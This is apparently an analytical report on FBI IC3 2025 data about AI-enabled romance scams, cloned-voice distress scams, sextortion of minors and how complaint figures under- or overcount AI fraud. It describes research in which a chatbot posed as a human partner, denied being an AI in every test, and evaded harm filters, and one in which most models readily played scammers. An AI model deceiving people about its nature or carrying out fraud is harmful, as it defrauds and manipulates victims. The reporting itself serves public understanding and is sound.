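Losses from such a hire are hard to express in dollars because the company may receive competent work for the salary it pays, and the cost of stolen source code may not become clear for years. Complaints about these workers may also fall under different crime types. The FBI discusses the North Korean workers under data breaches, which had 60 AI-related complaints and $4.3 million in losses in 2025, but IC3 might classify an employer's complaint as extortion if a worker threatened to publish stolen files. The 691 employment complaints therefore do not measure how many companies interviewed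 or hired someone who used AI to disguise their identity.

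## How are chat scripts and cloned voices used in romance and family emergency scams?

IC3 received 626 AI-related complaints of confidence/romance fraud in 2025, with losses of $19.0 million. That was 2.7% of all confidence/romance fraud complaints (23,159) and 2% of the losses ($929.3 million). Complaints that mentioned AI had an average loss of about $30,400, compared with $40,400 for the rest (calculated from the FBI's tables). In investment fraud and BEC, the AI-related complaints had the higher average loss.

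AI-related complaints in this category may have a lower average loss because more of them involve distress scams, in which the scammer poses as a relative in an emergency. A distress scammer usually has to finish before the victim reaches the real relative, while a romance scammer can collect money for months. Victims of distress scams may be more likely to mention AI because the FBI and the press have linked these calls to cloned voices.

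After describing how criminals use cloned voices in distress scams, the FBI adds, "Victims claimed losses over $5 million in 2025 to distress scams." The FBI does not make clear whether this figure covers only calls with cloned voices or all distress scams. If all the losses were AI-related, they would make up roughly a quarter of the $19.0 million. If the figure covers all distress scams, cloned voices could account for all, some or none of it. The FBI does not give the number of complaints.

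People over 60 filed 44% of all confidence/romance complaints. Their average loss was about $57,300, more than twice the average of $26,600 for everyone else.

### How a chatbot plays a romantic partner

In a traditional romance scam, the supposed partner asks for money directly, perhaps for a plane ticket or a hospital bill, instead of recommending a fake trading platform. Both kinds of scam depend on weeks of friendly conversation.

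Scammers used scripts for these conversations long before chatbots could write them. A Malaysian trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers in a Myanmar compound copied and pasted prepared dialogue, and that their training covered personality types and how to give a target "emotional value". A language model can write a suitable answer to almost anything the target says, including unexpected replies that a fixed script does little to help with.

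Keeping the character consistent is harder. A language model has no memory between replies, so a program has to send it the relevant information each time. Gressel and colleagues built an experimental program that prepared new instructions every morning, with the character's life story, a plan for the day, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages. With these summaries, a message on Friday could include a question about a job interview that someone had mentioned on Monday.

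Other parts of the program hid the usual signs of a chatbot. They split long answers into short messages, added small typing errors and delayed replies by a few minutes. The character went offline at night. If the other person stopped writing, the program used a model to check whether a friendly message would seem natural.

The same model can also translate. The software can run many conversations at once because it stores separate notes on each target, while a worker with dozens of chats open might confuse one target's children with another's.

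*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) suggests that AI may soon be cheaper for scammers than trafficked workers. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, had ten ordinary AI models play a seller who offers a free item but wants the delivery fee in advance. The same models played the buyers. The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations (61%), and running both sides cost about 2.5 cents per successful scam. Eight of the ten models played the scammer almost every time they were given the role, even though Squire used no tricks to get around their safety rules.

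A romance scam takes far longer, and real people surely pay less often than simulated buyers. But even if the AI cost 10,000 times as much per successful scam, it would cost $250, less than 1% of the average loss in a confidence/romance complaint.

Scammers can also steal large sums without AI. Derrick Van Yeboah posed as romantic partners and dealt with victims directly for more than nine years, according to CyberScoop's *Ghanaian national sentenced to 7 years in prison for stealing $10M*. ChatGPT has existed for about four years, so he must have worked without it for most of that time.

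### Do people trust an AI more than a human scammer?

Gressel and colleagues tested whether their program could win more trust than a person. They told volunteers the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them to chat with two partners on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was the program, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The volunteers believed both were human. Of the 32 who started, 22 finished.

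The volunteers trusted the AI more. If they had trusted both partners equally, a gap this large in the overall trust score would appear by chance less than 1% of the time (p = 0.007). They also reported more emotional trust in the AI and felt more connected to it. The AI scored only slightly higher on reliability, and that difference could more easily have been due to chance. The volunteers sent the AI 70–80% of their messages.

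On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers and the human 18%, a difference of about six people. But the AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, so some volunteers may have preferred one app to the other.

The human partners were also weaker competition than real scammers. They worked at a university and chatted as part of their jobs, while workers in scam compounds have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The volunteers had agreed to keep talking for a week, but real targets can stop replying at any time. Installing a free app is also a much smaller decision than sending someone your savings.

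When the researchers told the volunteers that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. The researchers attribute this to hindsight. Some volunteers had briefly suspected the AI during the week but accepted its explanations. People may also be fairly good at spotting an AI partner once they know to look for one.

Asking the partner directly whether they were an AI would not have helped. The researchers instructed three AI models to play the human character and asked each one five versions of the question, 20 times per version. None of the 300 answers identified the speaker as an AI.

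Automatic filters also did badly. The researchers used AI to write 250 week-long romance scam conversations, then checked them with three tools that detect harmful messages. Meta's tool flagged 98% of similar conversations about tax scams but only 2% of the romance conversations. Every romance conversation that the three tools flagged was flagged for the wrong reason. For example, OpenAI's tool labeled a friendly joke about awkwardness as harassment. Tax scammers make threats, which a filter can recognize, but the first weeks of a romance scam are mostly kind messages.

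A larger experiment, reported in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), also found that people can feel close to an AI they believe is human. The researchers had 492 students in Germany trade written answers to a series of questions with a partner in what looked like a live exchange. The partner's answers had been written in advance, either by real students or by a Google model that had invented six student characters in February 2024.

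Students who believed they were talking to a person felt closer to the AI than to real students when the questions were personal (4.48 versus 3.85 on a nine-point scale). With small talk, they felt closer to the real students, but that difference could have been due to chance. The AI's answers contained more personal and emotional language, which the researchers think made people feel closer to it. Students told that their partner was an AI felt less close, whether or not it was true.

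These were friendly exchanges between people of the same gender, and nobody asked for money. The two experiments suggest that AI models from 2024 and early 2025 could match or beat ordinary people at winning a stranger's trust, and today's models are probably better. Neither experiment compared AI with experienced scammers, so we don't know whether AI would take more money than they do.

### How a cloned-voice call works

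A criminal needs a recording of a relative's voice and some knowledge of the family to run a distress scam with a cloned voice. Videos on social media can provide both. Ten seconds of audio can be enough for a highly realistic clone, according to PsyPost.

Voice-cloning software is first trained on speech from many people. To clone a new voice, it analyzes distinctive features such as tone, accent, rhythm and even breathing patterns, according to *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025). It can then produce sentences in that voice that the person never said.

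The criminal can prepare a clip in advance from typed text, or speak during the call while software changes their voice. The criminal can't use a prepared clip to answer questions, but may not need to. In the clip, a supposed granddaughter can sob that she has been in an accident and say she is passing the phone to her "lawyer". The victim has never heard the lawyer before, so an accomplice can play that part in his own voice.

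A political case shows how little it can cost to make a recorded voice clone. In January 2024, tens of thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in President Biden's cloned voice telling them not to vote in the primary. According to *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025), the magician who made the audio received $150 and used a cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month.

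Criminals can also falsify the number that appears on the victim's phone, so the call seems to come from the relative or a police station. Then they demand quick payment. A caller posing as a lawyer may say that the victim's granddaughter will spend the night in jail unless bail arrives within the hour, and that a court order forbids the family to discuss the case. The supposed order discourages the victim from phoning someone who knows where the granddaughter really is.

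Finally, the criminals may send a courier to collect cash, or ask for a bank transfer, cryptocurrency or gift cards. Cash is especially hard to recover because there is no transfer for a bank to stop. Criminals can do all of this without AI, except clone the voice.

### Can people recognize a cloned voice?

Barrington and colleagues cloned the voices of 220 people and played pairs of short recordings to 304 listeners. When one recording was real and the other was a clone of that person's voice, the typical listener thought both recordings were of the same person 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real recordings of one person and 11% for recordings of two different people with similar voices.

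In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a similar test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners accepted a clone as the same person in 59% of their answers, and a second real recording in only 69%. The real recordings came from different interviews, and a person's voice can change with mood, health or microphone. People expect some variation in a familiar voice, so a clone can be slightly off and still be accepted.

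In a separate test, Barrington and colleagues asked 300 listeners whether single recordings were real or AI-generated, and the listeners correctly identified 61% of the clones. Listeners did worse in two similar tests in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), where they labeled clones as human almost as often as they did real voices.

| Study | Listeners | Listeners' answer | Clones | Real voices |
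|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Barrington and colleagues | 304 | "Same person" (median listener) | 83% | 100% |
| Tang and Groh | 1,290 | "Same person" | 59% | 69% |
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | "Real" | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, first test | 50 | "Human" | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, second test | 50 | "Human" | 70% | 72% |

The clones that Lavan and colleagues tested had some advantages. The researchers made each clone from about four minutes of speech, replaced clips with obvious faults, and removed breaths and background noise from both the real and the cloned recordings. A criminal can also discard bad clips, but may have only a few seconds of speech to work from.

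*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used scripts like those of real phone scammers. The 22 participants heard 16 clips and correctly identified only 37.5% as human or AI. They would have got 50% by guessing, but the researchers counted "unsure" as a wrong answer. The AI voices also did not imitate specific people.

Listeners' most common answer was "human" for six of the eight AI clips and "AI" for about five of the eight human clips. They took pauses and filler words such as "um" as signs of a real person, although the researchers had written these into every script.

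### What changes on a real call

Most people in these experiments heard strangers' voices, while a grandmother has known her grandson's voice for years. CREST, a British center for security research, suggests that familiarity may matter, but says the conditions in which people can recognize synthetic speech are "little understood".

Two smaller studies suggest that people do notice differences in cloned voices of people they know. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, researchers cloned the voices of pairs of friends. The friends rated clones of their own and each other's voices as no more trustworthy than the real recordings, and sometimes less, while strangers tended to prefer the clones. In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026), people who heard an animated character speak in a familiar person's cloned voice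 often recognized the person but pointed out differences. Neither study tested whether a clone could fool someone who believed a relative was in danger.

On a distress call, a voice that sounds wrong is easy to explain, because the relative may be crying or injured, or the connection may be poor. Ordinary phone calls also leave out the highest frequencies, which could hide flaws that a listener would hear through headphones. Background noise may not make a clone much harder to understand, since PsyPost reports that people understood cloned voices better than real ones in noisy conditions.

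The supposed relative's age may also help the criminal, since a grandchild's voice is usually young. *Listeners are biased towards voices of young speakers and female speakers* found that people were more inclined to think two recordings came from the same person when the speakers were young or female. It suggests that poor audio could make such voices even harder to tell apart.

It is less clear whether older listeners are easier to fool. *Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* reports that older people have more difficulty recognizing AI speech, and links this to how they process its rhythm and melody, not to hearing loss. Barrington and colleagues found no clear effect of age on accuracy, but their listeners' average age was 35.

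None of these experiments made people fear for a relative, which would be hard to do ethically. Panic probably makes people less likely to stop and check, and it may also lead them to pay despite their doubts. Bhatti and colleagues cite earlier research in which people went along with scam calls even while saying they were suspicious.

Training has not helped much so far. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not improve their judgments. In the study by Bhatti and colleagues, people who had taken part in cybersecurity programs misjudged an average of 9.6 of the 16 clips, compared with 10 for the whole group.

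Relatives may be a better safeguard than listening carefully to the voice. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 65 or over and found that they often relied on people they trusted for help detecting scams. Calling the relative back or asking for a family password works similarly, because neither check depends on how good the clone is.

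### Grandparent scams in court

On May 4, 2026, a federal judge in Pittsburgh sentenced Stefano Zanetti, a 44-year-old Canadian extradited from Panama, to 188 months in prison for his leading role in a grandparent scam. The judge also ordered him to pay victims $780,870 (Department of Justice, 2026). Money.ca's *The 'grandparent scam' just cost seniors up to $3.5M* reported that Zanetti had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering.

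Prosecutors can prove these charges, like most fraud charges, without showing how the callers produced their voices, so the convictions do not establish that anyone used AI. Even if investigators suspect voice cloning, they may have little reason to prove it when a false story and a payment are enough for a conviction.

Other prosecutions involved operations with many human workers. In Vermont, a federal judge sentenced Dave Leblanc of Florida to 37 months in prison for his part in a scheme that took millions of dollars from older Americans. Dozens of people took part in different roles, with some posing as lawyers and bail bondsmen, according to Valley News (2025). In a Kentucky case, callers in Canadian call centers told older people that a grandchild or other relative had an emergency, according to the IRS's *Canadian man is the sixth and final defendant sentenced* (2025).

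A human caller can pose as a grandson without being a good impersonator, by sobbing "Grandpa, it's me" and waiting for the victim to say a name. The listening studies also suggest that some people will accept the wrong voice. In Tang and Groh's study, listeners judged real recordings of two different people to be of the same person 26% of the time. The speakers in each pair shared a gender, an age group and a broad accent or background, as a scam caller and a grandson might.

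Listeners accepted cloned voices more than twice as often, at 59%, so cloning could give criminals a real advantage on each call. But criminals would have to find a recording and a family connection for every target. A call center can instead phone hundreds of people and hang up on anyone who doubts the story, which many criminals may find easier and just as profitable.

### Why are the reported losses so small?

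A 2023 survey by the security software company McAfee suggests that cloned-voice scams are common. Of about 7,000 adults in seven countries, one in ten said they had been the target of an AI voice scam, and another 15% said it had happened to someone they knew. One in ten American adults would be more than 25 million people. IC3 received only 626 AI-related confidence/romance complaints in 2025, and some of those must have been about romance scams.

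The survey asked about any past experience, while IC3's figure covers one year. Most scam calls probably fail, and few people file a federal complaint about a call that cost them nothing. Some victims who lose money may be too ashamed to report it, or may report it only to their bank or the local police.

Complaints about cloned voices may also be missing from the FBI's figure. Some victims never mention AI, and IC3 might classify a call from a fake police officer as government impersonation and a fake kidnapping as extortion. Other cloned-voice complaints could be among the 8,868 AI-related complaints with no published crime type.

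But the survey could also greatly overstate the problem, because people often mistake real voices for AI. Listeners in the studies by Barrington and Lavan and their colleagues labeled between 28% and 38% of real voices as AI-generated. If scammers phoned 1,000 people using their own voices, and those people made mistakes at the same rate, 280 to 380 of them would wrongly report an AI call. Victims might make this mistake less often, since listeners in the experiments knew that some of the voices were AI-generated. But anyone who has read about voice cloning may also suspect that a caller's voice is fake.

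Questions about friends and relatives can inflate the results further, because many people may know the same victim. McAfee also sells scam protection, so it benefits if people believe scams are common.

Total losses from distress scams are almost certainly higher than the $5 million reported. Zanetti alone must repay an amount equal to about 16% of that figure, although his crimes may have taken place in earlier years. But victims of human callers can also fail to report scams, so missing reports are not evidence that criminals often use cloned voices. Recordings of scam calls would be better evidence, because experts could check them for signs of cloning without relying on what a frightened grandparent remembers.

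## Did cybercrime against minors rise?

People under 20 filed 74% more complaints with IC3 in 2025 than in 2024, but part of the increase came from more people giving their age. A rough estimate that adjusts for this puts the 2025 total about 40% above 2024's and only about 10% above 2023's.

The 2025 report is the first with a separate section on complainants aged 17 or younger. They filed 13,168 complaints with losses of $12,988,892, an average of $986 per complaint. Extortion was the most common crime type, with 5,151 complaints, followed by personal data breaches, with 1,510.

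A few large claims may account for much of the money lost. Investment fraud made up $4.74 million, from only 237 complaints. Minors in Georgia filed 2.4% of the complaints but lost $3.09 million, almost a quarter of the national total. Minors in California filed nearly five times as many complaints as those in Georgia but lost less than a quarter as much.

Some of the largest claims may have come from adults who entered the wrong age. For example, nine data breach complaints had combined losses of $1.69 million. IC3's definition of that crime type excludes break-ins to personal accounts and devices, so the victims are mostly organizations.

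The section also leaves out many crimes against children because it classifies complaints by the age of the person who files. If a father reports a crime against his daughter and gives his own age, his complaint does not count as one from a minor.

### Was there a "serious rise"?

The FBI says recent trends indicate "a serious rise in cybercrimes targeting minors". It attributes the rise to cyberbullying, sextortion and online grooming. *Sextortion* means threatening to publish sexual images of someone to get money or more images. *Grooming* means winning a child's trust in order to abuse them. The section on minors has no figures for earlier years, so readers cannot use it to check the claim.

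The figures for Crimes Against Children, a label for sexual abuse and exploitation, also don't show whether cybercrime against minors rose. The label had 4,472 complaints in 2024, when it was a crime type, and 7,239 in 2025, when it was a descriptor. In 2024 an analyst had to choose between extortion and Crimes Against Children for a boy's sextortion complaint, but in 2025 the same complaint could have both labels. The count could therefore have risen even if the number of crimes had stayed the same.

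A better comparison uses people under 20, an age group in both years' reports. SOAX, a company that sells web data services, reports 18,174 complaints from this group in 2023, with losses of $40.7 million. The FBI's *2023 IC3 Elder Fraud Annual Report* says that only about half of that year's complaints included an age. The last column below is a calculation that assumes young people are as likely as everyone else to give their age.

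| Year | Complaints from people under 20 | Share of all complaints with an age | Estimate if everyone had given an age |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 18,174 | About 50% | About 36,000 |
| 2024 | 17,993 | 63% | About 28,500 |
| 2025 | 31,254 | 78% | About 40,000 |

On this estimate, 2024 was an unusually low year, which makes the increase in 2025 look larger. Total complaints rose by 15% between 2023 and 2025, so young people's share may not have grown.

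Most people in the under-20 group are also not minors. Of the group's complaints, 13,168 came from people aged 17 or younger and 18,086, or 58%, came from 18- and 19-year-olds. The 18- and 19-year-olds account for about four-fifths of the group's losses, which tripled from $22.5 million in 2024 to $67.1 million in 2025. The increase in complaints could have come mainly from these young adults.

The FBI appears to have filled the 2024 report's table of crimes by age group with data from 2023, so the table probably can't show how extortion changed between 2024 and 2025. It lists 6,540 extortion complaints from people under 20, half of the 13,110 in the 2025 report. Its losses for people under 20 add up to $40.7 million, which matches the 2023 total and is far above the $22.5 million that the FBI gives for 2024. It also lists $6.1 million in losses from threats of violence for people in their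 thirties, more than three times the 2024 total for all ages.

If the table contains 2023 data, extortion complaints from young people doubled over two years. But extortion complaints from all ages rose 85% in the same period, and many more people gave their age. Some complaints that used to fall under Crimes Against Children probably moved to extortion too. These figures are little evidence that extortion grew faster among young people than among everyone else.

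IC3's sextortion totals for 2024 and 2025 are also difficult to compare because they may not measure the same thing. IC3 received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion in 2025. For 2024, CyberScoop's *10 key numbers from the 2024 FBI IC3 report* (2025) gives 54,936 complaints, 59% more than the year before, but that figure covers "sextortion and other forms of extortion".

Evidence from outside IC3 more strongly supports a rise in sextortion. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is a US nonprofit that collects reports of child sexual exploitation, mostly from technology companies. NCMEC (2026) counted more than 50,000 reports of financially motivated sextortion in 2025, up from more than 36,000 in 2024.

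Some of this increase may reflect the REPORT Act of 2024, which requires companies to report the online enticement of children, a category that includes sextortion. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the law affected the number of enticement reports, which rose 158% to 1.4 million.

Reports are rising in the United Kingdom too. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, helps run a service where people under 18 can report images of themselves. IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* says that sextortion reports to this service in 2026 have already passed the total for 2025, and that 95% involved boys. A new duty on American companies would not explain that increase, though greater awareness might. AP's *As teen sextortion surges* (2026) reported in November that recent changes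 by technology companies had not stopped the surge in the United States, and that some had made young people more vulnerable.

### Sextortion, grooming and "764"

Sextortion can start on any app, website or game where people meet. The victim usually thinks they are talking to someone their own age who wants a relationship, or someone offering something of value. Once the criminal has an intimate image, they start threatening the victim.

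Many victims of financially motivated sextortion are teenage boys, and the criminal often demands money as soon as a boy sends an image. Other offenders want more images or a meeting in person, and may spend much longer grooming a child first. NCMEC has found that offenders now move conversations to private and encrypted apps sooner. Some of these apps report little or nothing to NCMEC, which makes related cases harder to connect.

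People under 20 made 11,316 of the 75,000 sextortion submissions to IC3, and people in their twenties made almost twice as many. The total therefore doesn't measure crimes against children.

Some groups coerce children for reasons other than money. The FBI is investigating a violent online network known as "764", whose members pressure children into harming themselves or animals, sometimes on a live stream. Some victims have died. *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (Levine, Thomas and Bruggeman, 2025) describes a loose network whose members befriend teenagers on popular platforms before coercing them.

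The Washington Times (2026) reported that by February 2026 the FBI was investigating more than 350 people linked to 764 and its offshoots, with all 56 of its field offices involved. In March, the FBI published an open letter about a sharp increase in the network's activity. *Prosecuting 764*, a study of federal charges by Rottweiler, Harms and colleagues, opens by citing the letter. The number of investigations is a weak measure of growth, since it also depends on how many agents the FBI assigns to the problem.

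NCMEC's figures have a similar weakness. The organization received more than 3,000 reports of what it calls sadistic online exploitation in 2025, over 125% more than in 2024, but it says the increase is largely due to better reporting by companies.

### Extortion without a real image

AI lets criminals commit sextortion without first getting a nude image from the child. They can take an ordinary photo from the child's social media account, use an AI tool to turn it into a fake nude, and threaten to send it to classmates. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a guide to these risks, describes cases in which a child refused to send an image and the offender then made one to use as blackmail.

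The threat can work even when the child knows the picture is fake, because the child may doubt that classmates or parents will believe it is fake. Criminals can also bluff about having an image. The FBI says that in some cases they claim in their first message to a child that they already have a revealing one.

Very little of the reported cybercrime against minors appears in the FBI's AI figures. In 2025, minors filed 355 AI-related complaints (2.7% of their complaints), with losses of $126,391 (1% of their losses). Complainants of all ages filed 214 complaints that had both the AI Related and Crimes Against Children descriptors, with combined losses of $9,866.

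The AI label should work better here than for other crimes in one respect, because a girl who has never taken a nude photo knows at once that a nude picture of her is fabricated. But in her complaint she may call it "fake" or "edited" without mentioning AI.

The federal Take It Down Act, passed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish certain intimate images of real people, including realistic fabricated ones. It also criminalizes threats to publish them in order to extort or intimidate someone. Maximum sentences are longer when the images show a minor. Federal law already treated an image as child sexual abuse material if someone had altered it to show an identifiable child in sexually explicit conduct. Some fake nudes may not meet that definition, but the new law can apply to them.

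Since May 2026, the act has also required many websites and apps to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. This helps after someone posts an image, but most sextortion happens in private messages before anything is public.

NCMEC runs a separate service, also called Take It Down, for people who appear in explicit images taken before they were 18. It creates a code from each image and gives the codes to participating platforms, which can search for matching files. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 submissions covering over 273,000 images and videos. The service can't create a code without a copy of the image, which a child who has only received a threat may not have.

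### What NCMEC's AI figures count

NCMEC received 1.5 million reports in 2025 that involved both generative AI and child sexual exploitation. That is more than 4,000 times the number of AI-related complaints that minors filed with IC3, but the two figures measure very different things. About 1.1 million of NCMEC's reports came from Amazon AI Services, which had found suspected abuse material in data for training AI models. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), these reports contained no information that investigators could act on.

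That leaves more than 400,000 reports, which NCMEC divides by how AI was involved.

| What the reports describe | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---:|
| Abuse material in AI training data (without Amazon's reports) | More than 12,000 |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material | More than 7,000 |
| Users who tried to generate it with an uploaded file and written instructions | More than 30,000 |
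| Users who used AI on an abuse file without written instructions | More than 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | More than 3,000 |
| A link to AI, but too little detail to tell how it was used | More than 200,000 |

None of these categories is specific to sextortion, so the figures do not show how many children have received threats involving fabricated images. They also don't count victims, because one user can lead to many reports and one picture can circulate for years. NCMEC has identified more than 275 children who appear in AI-generated abuse material, and in many cases the offender was someone in the child's life.

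The number of reports grew from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and more than 400,000 in 2025, even without Amazon's. Companies may have become better at looking for this material, but the amount of it is probably growing too. The IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

NCMEC's experience also suggests that adding a question about AI to IC3's form would not by itself produce a reliable count. Since October 2023, companies have been able to mark a file as AI-generated when they report it to NCMEC. They marked just over 11,000 images and videos by the end of 2025, while NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 in reports from 2023 to 2025. NCMEC could correct the omissions because its staff had the files, but IC3's analysts do not have such files to check.

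### Why do dollar losses say so little about this harm?

Minors' extortion complaints had an average loss of $91, mainly because children have little money to take. Gift cards and other prepaid cards were the most common way for minors to pay criminals, at 31% of the transactions they reported for all types of crime. The loss is zero if an offender demands more images instead of money, and it is also zero for most victims of 764.

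Ranking crimes against minors by losses therefore misleads about which do the most damage. The nine data breach complaints account for more than three times the losses of all 5,151 extortion complaints. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who died by suicide after financially motivated sextortion, a harm that IC3's loss figures cannot measure.

IC3 also receives reports of only part of the problem because NCMEC is the main place to report child sexual exploitation. Federal law requires US companies to tell NCMEC when they become aware of suspected abuse material, enticement or child sex trafficking on their services. Companies sent 21.2 million of the 21.3 million reports NCMEC received in 2025. IC3 relies on a child or an adult to file a complaint, and a frightened or ashamed child may never do so. IC3 referred more than 5,700 submissions involving minors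 to NCMEC in 2025.

Adding the two organizations' figures together would count some crimes twice. It would also mix mostly American complaints with reports from around the world, since 77% of NCMEC's reports in 2025 concerned uploads by users outside the United States.

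## How much AI-enabled fraud do the figures miss or overstate?

People very probably lost more than $893 million in 2025 to criminals who used AI in some way, but nobody has a sound estimate of the amount. The Consumer Federation of America, an association of consumer groups, estimates $6.3 billion. It calculated this by multiplying the FBI's $893 million by about seven, a factor taken from a 2017 survey that did not ask about AI.

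The FBI's count leaves out some AI-enabled fraud because many victims never file a complaint with IC3, and many who do file never noticed the AI. It also wrongly includes some complaints that mention AI the criminal only pretended to have or never used.

Correcting for one of these errors does not fix the others. Suppose that victims lose $1 billion to AI-enabled fraud in a year and report $300 million of it to IC3, but the victims who notice and mention the AI account for only $60 million of that. IC3 also mislabels as AI-related $40 million in losses from complaints about fake trading bots and human callers with flat voices, so it publishes a total of $100 million. An analyst who knows that 30% of losses reach IC3 would divide by 0.3 and get $333 million, a third of the right answer. The analyst would have scaled up the $40 million in mislabeled losses and left out the $240 million in reported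 losses from victims who didn't mention AI.

### What the gap in investment fraud can show

Complaints that mention AI account for 7.3% of investment losses ($632 million of $8.6 billion). The FBI takes this low share as a sign that many victims do not notice AI.

The 7.3% figure depends on three unknowns: how often criminals used AI, how often their victims mentioned it, and how often victims mentioned AI when criminals had not used it. Very different combinations of these can produce 7.3%. The scenarios below are invented, and all percentages are shares of losses.

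| Scenario | Criminals used AI | Their victims mentioned it | Other victims mentioned AI | Share labeled AI-related |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AI is everywhere but hidden | 90% | 8% | 1% | 7.3% |
| AI is rare but obvious | 8% | 80% | 1% | 7.3% |
| AI is mostly a sales pitch | 2% | 50% | 6.4% | 7.3% |

The FBI's reading fits the first scenario, but its figures fit the other two equally well. By the FBI's reasoning, any low count would also prove that AI use was hidden. Ransomware victims filed only 16 complaints that mentioned AI, with no losses, but few people would conclude that AI must be behind all $32.3 million in ransomware losses.

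The FBI's conclusion may still be right, because other sources offer better evidence for it. All 34 scam insiders whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI said their operations used ChatGPT every day, and victims cannot see a worker pasting messages into a chatbot. This evidence favors something closer to the first scenario, at least if correcting a few sentences counts as using AI.

To settle the question, investigators would need to compare victims' complaints with evidence of what the criminals did. Police who raid a scam compound could match the phones and chatbot accounts they seize to IC3 complaints, then check how many of those complaints mention AI. AI companies could do something similar with accounts they close for fraud, since scam workers paste their targets' messages into chatbots.

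The FBI could also draw a random sample of investment complaints, with and without the AI label, and ask the complainants for the messages and videos they saved. A sample of 400 would estimate most percentages to within about five percentage points. The sample would need extra cases with large losses, because a few of those make up much of the total loss. The FBI could identify fake trading bots and some deepfakes from the saved material, but could seldom prove that a chatbot had written a text message.

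### What victims told Gallup

Surveys can find victims who never contacted the authorities. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), conducted with the Stop Scams Alliance, surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026. Its funders included JPMorganChase, AT&T and Meta. Gallup recruits panel members at random, mostly by phone number, so the results should represent American adults much better than complaints do.

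About 6% of adults told Gallup that a scammer had tricked them out of money in 2025. Gallup estimates that this amounts to 15.1 million people and $68 billion in losses. The survey covered scams by phone, by mail and in person as well as online. It left out identity theft and card fraud unless the criminal had personally tricked the victim.

Gallup based its $68 billion national total only on respondents' own losses, which averaged $4,371. It also reports an average loss of $5,578, but that figure includes scams against other members of the respondent's household. Multiplying it by 15.1 million people would give $84 billion. The median loss for all the scams was $500.

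Gallup's 95% confidence interval for the $68 billion estimate is wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion, mainly because a few large losses strongly affect the average. Each respondent represents about 52,000 adults, so one respondent who lost $500,000 would add roughly $26 billion to the national estimate.

A survey of this size will also usually miss the very large losses that dominate IC3's figures. In 2025, 18,589 people told IC3 that they had lost more than $100,000 in cases involving cryptocurrency. If they were the only such victims in the country, a random sample of 5,173 adults would have about a 30% chance of including at least one. Gallup says the costlier scams in its survey ran to "tens of thousands of dollars". The survey is therefore a good source on common scams but a poor one on rare, ruinous losses, many of which come from investment fraud.

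#### The 12% figure

In 12% of the scams, respondents said AI or a deepfake was involved. This is more than five times AI's share of IC3 complaints (2.2%), but the two percentages measure different things.

Gallup asked respondents whether the scam had included each of several features, such as an advance fee, an investment opportunity or the use of AI. IC3's form has no item on AI, so complainants have to mention it unprompted. Gallup's percentage also covers only scams in which someone lost money, while IC3's covers every complaint, including those about phishing emails that fooled nobody.

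The 12% is a share of the 472 respondents who described a scam against themselves or someone in their household, so it represents only about 57 people. Gallup gives a margin of error of 5.2 percentage points for this group, but that applies to results near 50%. For a result of 12%, the margin is about 3.4 points, which gives a range of roughly 9% to 15%.

Respondents decided for themselves whether the scammer had used AI, and Gallup cautions that victims may find it hard to detect. Some who answered yes were describing a scam against a spouse or parent, and may have known little about how it worked. Because the question asked whether the scam included AI, a victim who paid for a nonexistent trading bot could also reasonably say yes. The survey therefore avoids one error in IC3's count, the missing victims, but shares the other two.

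Still, the difference between 12% and 2.2% suggests that IC3 would receive many more mentions of AI if it asked about it. If 12% of complainants had answered yes to a direct question, the 2025 count would have been about 121,000 instead of 22,364. Some of the extra answers would be guesses. In the voice experiments described earlier, people often mistook real voices for AI, and a question that names AI would encourage the same mistake.

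The 12% is a share of scams, not of money, so applying it to the $68 billion does not give a reliable estimate of losses to AI-enabled fraud. One elaborate investment scam can cost victims as much as a thousand fake online shops. The resulting $8.2 billion is fairly close to the Consumer Federation's $6.3 billion, but there is no reason to expect the two calculations to agree.

#### How many victims tell the FBI?

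Most victims told someone about the scam. They told a bank or other financial institution in 55% of cases, a payment app in 25%, and state or local police in 18%. Only 7% reported it to federal law enforcement, which includes IC3, and 10% to the FTC.

Among respondents who said the victim had not reported the scam, 75% said the victim did not think reporting it would help recover the money, and 58% said uncertainty about where to report was a factor. Victims were more likely to report larger losses to the FTC or a federal law enforcement agency. They reported 3% of losses under $125, 11% of those between $125 and $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more.

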